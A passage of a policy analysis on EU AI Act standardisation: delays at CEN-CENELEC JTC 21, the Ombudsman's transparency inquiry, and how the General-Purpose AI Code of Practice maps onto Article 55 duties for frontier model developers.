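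The drafters would probably have discovered the mismatch in the definition of risk without any published analysis, at the latest when they filled in the Z annex. An early analysis could still have saved them time and made it harder to argue for adopting the international text unchanged. The evidence supports the view that the analyses influenced the quality and risk management standards in this way, but it doesn't show that JTC 21 would otherwise have chosen differently.

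The case is weaker for the postponement. Legislators acted because the standards were late. At JTC 21's meeting in November 2025, Commission representatives blamed the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. Smith attributes the delay to heated disputes over working methods, participation and governance, the scale of the task, and the slow search for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. As an editor of the standards, he has a reason to emphasise how hard they were to write, but a single draft received hundreds of requests for reconsideration, which supports his account.

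The gaps also contributed to the delay. If ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 had fitted the Act, JTC 21 could have adopted them within months. Because they didn't, the committee had to write new standards and agree on questions that the international documents had left to each company. The gap analyses described this problem but didn't cause it. At most, they added to the delay by leading the Commission to insist on better drafts.

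Lobbying may explain other parts of the 2026 amendment better than it explains the delay. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates Siemens chair’s appointment as AI envoy*, citing Politico Europe, names Siemens as one of the main supporters of removing products covered by EU machinery rules from the Act. The amendment did change how the Act applies to machinery, but this doesn't show that companies slowed the standards down or caused the new dates. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, says a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. That would affect what the standards require, but those companies might just as well finish them sooner.

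The same group's complaint also shows why outsiders find such claims hard to test. A March 2025 survey of JTC 21 found that more than half of its experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independents. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But a head count doesn't show who does the drafting, and an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients. The complaint included a request that consultants disclose those clients.

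### Closed drafting and the Ombudsman's request

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the complaint in September 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the names of the experts' employers, meeting minutes and working documents made public. It cited two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development. In 2024 it held that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards that are part of EU law.

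The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. Until then, the Commission would refuse access to drafts and supporting documents, because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC, which charges for its standards. The Commission also said it did not hold the experts' affiliations. CEN-CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who other participants work for.

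The commercial argument is fairly strong for a nearly finished draft, which some companies might use instead of buying the standard. It is much weaker for an agenda or a list of participants, which companies couldn't use to build a quality management system. The complainant also wanted conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict. The Commission has a better argument here, because such a rule would exclude AI providers, and JTC 21 already lacks technical experts. But the committee could disclose who its members work for without excluding anyone.

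In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring role but considered the transparency of the process an open issue. She noted that the Court had ruled on finished standards and had not decided whether the public should also see minutes, agendas and lists of participants. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to ensure more transparency in the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman's requests are not legally binding, so the outcome depends on the Commission and on how far it can influence two private organisations.

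For someone who wants to check coverage from outside, access depends on the stage of the standard:

| Stage | What an outsider can get | What the outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Project lists, newsletters and titles | Which subjects the committee plans to cover |
| Public enquiry | The full draft, through a national standards body | Coverage, clause by clause, while comments can still change the text |
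| Between enquiry and publication | Little beyond the stage of the project | Hardly anything about changes to the draft |
| Published but not yet cited | The final text, for a fee | Coverage and changes since the enquiry, but not the reasons for them |
| Cited | The final text, with a right of access under the 2024 ruling | Coverage and the claims in the Z annex |

The enquiry is the best time for an outside gap analysis. The accelerated procedure makes the enquiry more important, because if CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, the national bodies won't vote on the text again. ETUC warns that some countries close their consultation before the overall deadline, so an analyst should check the national date first.

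An analyst should also keep a copy of the enquiry draft where its terms allow. Suppose the draft on datasets requires providers to test whether their data represent older job applicants, and the published standard only recommends it. By comparing the two texts, the analyst could see that "shall" had become "should". Without minutes or affiliations, though, the analyst couldn't tell whether the committee found the test technically impossible or whether companies that would have had to run it objected. A drafter who wanted to restore the requirement would need to know the reason to decide whether to develop a better test or seek a political decision.

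## What was done about the gaps for general-purpose models

Nobody had started writing standards for general-purpose models, while those for high-risk AI systems were late. The Commission's standardisation request covers only high-risk systems and, as the JRC notes, excludes the duties for general-purpose models. Developers of these models instead have a code of practice, some voluntary guidance and, in California, a law that refers to standards without naming any.

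### The missing request

Article 40 of the AI Act requires the Commission to request standards for all the requirements on high-risk systems, but for the duties on general-purpose models only "as applicable" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). This wording lets the Commission decide whether and when to request standards for those duties. The article also requires it to request work on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, but that item in a list of planned work doesn't count as coverage of systemic risk.

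Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the code of practice and would start on standards for general-purpose models only after feedback from its use. He warned that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. The Commission does not appear to have requested these standards by October 2026.

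The 2030 date is plausible but may be optimistic. EN 18286, the quality management standard, took about 41 months from the Commission's first request in May 2023 to citation in October 2026. If the Commission requested a standard on systemic risk in January 2027 and the work took as long, citation would come around June 2030. But EN 18286 was the first of its group to finish, and its drafters could build on decades of quality management, while no comparable text exists on loss of control.

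European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. At that pace, the date would move to early 2033. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut the average to four years. The proposal would also let companies use interim results to support conformity, and let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. Both changes would suit frontier AI, but the Parliament and the Council still have to agree to them.

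### What signing the Code gives a developer

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations or designated by the Commission. This chapter sets out ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

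The Act treats a code as a temporary substitute for a standard. Article 55(2), in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, lets providers rely on one "until a harmonised standard is published". The legal effects differ:

| Way to show compliance | What the provider gets | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a cited harmonised standard (none exists yet) | A presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers | An authority can still try to prove that the provider doesn't comply |
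| Sign and follow the Code | A method that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have accepted as adequate | The provider still has to satisfy the AI Office, since following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance |
| Use another method | Freedom to choose the measures | The provider has to show that its method is adequate, without a text accepted in advance |

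In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other providers get. This advantage is weaker than a presumption of conformity. A signatory can show that it did what the Commission recommended, but the AI Office can still find that this wasn't enough for a particular model.

The Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, whose safety framework is one of the five that Ziosi and colleagues compared with standards, isn't on the list. Meta has the same duties under Article 55 for any model with systemic risk, but has to show compliance in its own way.

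The Act as adopted in 2024 gave the Commission two stronger powers. It could approve a code and give it general validity throughout the Union (SpringLex, 2024). It could also write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025 (*Article 56*). The Code was published about three weeks before that date, so the Commission had no need for common rules. The 2026 amendment may have changed either power.

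For the first year, the AI Office couldn't enforce the duties. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August it sent its first binding requests for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

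### The Code beside Article 55

Article 55(1) contains four duties (activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces most of its text). The table pairs each duty with the parts of the Code that deal with it.

| Duty in Article 55(1) | Part of the Code | Main requirements | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 | State-of-the-art tests of what the model can do and tends to do, plus open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour | Which methods are state of the art |
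| (b) Assess and reduce systemic risks | Commitments 1 to 5 | A written framework, risk scenarios, estimates of probability and severity, a decision on whether the risks are acceptable, and safeguards | How much risk is acceptable |
| (c) Track and report serious incidents | Commitment 9 | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident | Whether an event is a serious incident |
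| (d) Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 | A goal that names the attackers to defend against, and measures that meet it | Whether to prepare for attackers stronger than the stated minimum |

The other three commitments cover reports to the AI Office, responsibilities and resources inside the company, and records, and they support all four duties. Pairing commitments with duties is an interpretation, because Samwald and colleagues cite Article 55(1) as a whole under each commitment, not its separate duties. The Z annex of a harmonised standard would need a more exact mapping to the legal duties.

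The gap is clearest for duty (a). The Act requires providers to use "standardised protocols and tools" for their evaluations, but no harmonised standard defines any. The Code instead requires providers to use the state of the art, which changes over time.

The Code closes much of the gap in risk identification left by the ISO/IEC and NIST documents. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of many people or of powerful decision-makers. Unlike NIST's profile for generative AI, the Code explicitly includes loss of control and treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories must also search for risks beyond these four.

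The incident rules are the most precise part. After learning of its model's involvement, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. If the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 counted as a serious incident, OpenAI, as a signatory, had five days to send a first report.

Security is harder to judge. At a minimum, the developer must plan for insiders and for outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A foreign intelligence service could have far greater resources. The Code mentions "other expected threat actors", so protection against governments depends on whether the developer expects them to attack. A developer is exempt from the entire security commitment if its model is less capable than one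 that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, so the exemption is reasonable.

### From a biological risk to a decision

An invented case shows how the commitments work together. A developer is about to release a model that might help people make biological weapons.

1. The developer has to assess this risk because it is one of the four.
2. It writes a scenario in which someone without scientific training uses the model to plan and make a weapon.
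3. It tests the model on a harmless stand-in task. With the model's help, 24% of untrained volunteers complete the task, compared with 4% without it.
4. It estimates the probability and severity of harm.
5. It applies its own limit, under which the risk is unacceptable if 30% of volunteers can complete the task. Tests can miss what a determined user could get from a model, so it adds a safety margin of ten percentage points. Since 24 + 10 = 34, the model fails.
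6. The developer adds filters and repeats the assessment. Now 9% of volunteers succeed, and 9 + 10 = 19, so it may release the model.
7. It sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and states when the justification would no longer hold. If someone later publishes a way past the filters, the developer has to update the report and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

Under ISO 31000, the developer could have avoided all seven steps by never listing the risk.

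Step 5 is the weak point. With a limit of 40% instead of 30%, the model would have passed at 34% without any filters. The developer must explain in its framework why its limit keeps the risk acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge the explanation, but the Code contains no figure to compare the limit with. Step 4 doesn't have to constrain the decision much either, because the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate". The Code therefore doesn't ensure the numerical link between capability and harm that Campos and colleagues want.

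The rules on outside testing are stronger than those in most developers' own frameworks. Evaluators must be financially independent of the developer. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These rules address much of the Oxford group's concern about testers the developer controls. The developer still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, but must publish them. It also doesn't have to give evaluators this access if it can show that the model is about as safe as an earlier one.

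### Systems that neither set of rules covers well

The safety chapter applies to models, and the standards from JTC 21 will apply to high-risk systems. A product built on a powerful model may be covered by neither. For example, a small company might build an agent that writes and installs software, using another company's model. The model's developer has to assess the risk of large cyberattacks under Article 55. But writing software isn't normally a high-risk use, so the small company doesn't have to meet Articles 9 to 15, and the requested standards won't cover which commands its agent may run without approval.

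Samwald and colleagues partly allow for this by having the model's developer consider the software it can reasonably foresee others building around the model, but the developer can't foresee every product. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Security rules for software products, including the Cyber Resilience Act, may cover part of the gap.

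A gap analysis should therefore state whether it examines the model, the system or both. An analyst who compared the Code with the high-risk standards could mark "risk management" as covered in both and still miss the coding agent.

### Voluntary guidance and California's law

Researchers at Berkeley wrote a profile that adapts the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 to general-purpose models, mainly for developers of the largest ones. The profile keeps NIST's functions but makes them more specific. For biological misuse, for example, a developer would list foreseeable misuses under Map, have a red team test for them under Measure, and decide under Manage whether to go ahead.

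The profile gives willing developers better instructions, but it is voluntary, like the framework it builds on, so a developer that doesn't want to look for risks can ignore it.

California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how they incorporate national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. But few standards address these risks. A developer could truthfully write that it follows ISO 31000, and readers would learn nothing about how it guards against loss of control. Until better standards exist, the law's other requirements, such as those on thresholds and safeguards, matter more.

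The same problem limits a useful provision in the Code. Samwald and colleagues allow that an international standard may serve for the parts of the safety chapter it covers, but someone has to work out which parts those are. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, might help with assigning responsibilities, but it wouldn't replace the duty to assess the four named risks. A clause-by-clause comparison of the Code with existing standards would be immediately useful here, though it would have no legal force.

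### Whether to standardise now

The argument for starting soon is mostly about cost and comparability. In *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, Christoph (2026) calls for evaluations, documentation and incident reports in a form that regulators in different countries can use. A company could then prepare one set of evidence instead of several. He accepts that countries with their own AI ambitions may still prefer domestic rules.

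Comparability is a real problem. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent. One laboratory gives it a single attempt and reports 10%. Another gives it ten attempts and counts any success:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Both results are correct, but someone comparing the two reports could think they describe very different models. A rule on how many attempts to allow would fix this.

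The same example shows how an immature harmonised standard could be worse than none. If a standard fixed the number of attempts at ten, and criminals could later make 100, their chance of succeeding at least once would exceed 99.99%. Developers could still report 65% and conform to the standard. If the Commission had cited the standard, developers would also have a presumption of conformity with the law, and an authority would have to argue against a test that the EU had endorsed.

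Before the Act was in force, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) warned in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that immature standards would make compliance expensive and enforcement inconsistent, but also that precise standards are hard to write for a technology this new and complex. They treated general-purpose AI as a separate problem with its own difficulties.

Waiting also has a drawback, since it leaves developers to judge their own work. The Code defines best practice as what providers of these models accept among themselves, and the state of the art as going beyond that. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to decide which measures qualify or how to settle competing claims. A developer could declare its own evaluation state of the art, and the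 AI Office would have no agreed procedure for testing the claim.

They propose that a measure should qualify if developers can feasibly adopt it, its benefits are proportionate to its burden, and outsiders can verify the claims about it. Anyone, including academics and civil society groups, could submit evidence. The AI Office would decide which measures qualify, with help from a panel of scientists. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the same memo, adds that the office should keep a register of current measures, which it could update much faster than a committee can revise a standard.

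The criteria won't settle every case. For example, one filter might let through 100 of every 1,000 dangerous requests and add 2% to computing costs, while another lets through 10 and adds 20%. Someone has to decide how much the extra protection is worth. The memo favours the more demanding measure where risks are high or uncertain, which helps but doesn't quantify the trade-off. Verification can also conflict with security, since publishing a test for biological weapons might help people who want to make them. The memo accepts partial disclosure in such cases, so outsiders can check less.

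Some of the same people worked on several of these documents. Marta Ziosi helped lead one of the groups that drafted the Code, led the Oxford comparison and is an author of the memo. Her experience makes the memo better informed, but its support for the Code's reliance on the state of the art isn't independent.

Whether to standardise now or wait depends partly on the subject, because some subjects are more mature than others. Incident reports are ready for a standard. The Code already lists nine kinds of information to include, and agreeing on a common format doesn't require new science. Evaluation reporting is nearly ready too. A standard could require every developer to state how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and which safeguards were switched off, without prescribing the test itself. With that information, readers could have reconciled the 10% and 65% figures.

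Researchers still disagree about how to test for loss of control, so a register of tests that the AI Office revises as methods improve is a better choice for now than a harmonised standard. The register wouldn't settle the limits on acceptable risk, because those depend on a decision about how much danger the public should bear. The AI Office would still have to judge each developer's figure case by case, such as the 30% in the biological example.
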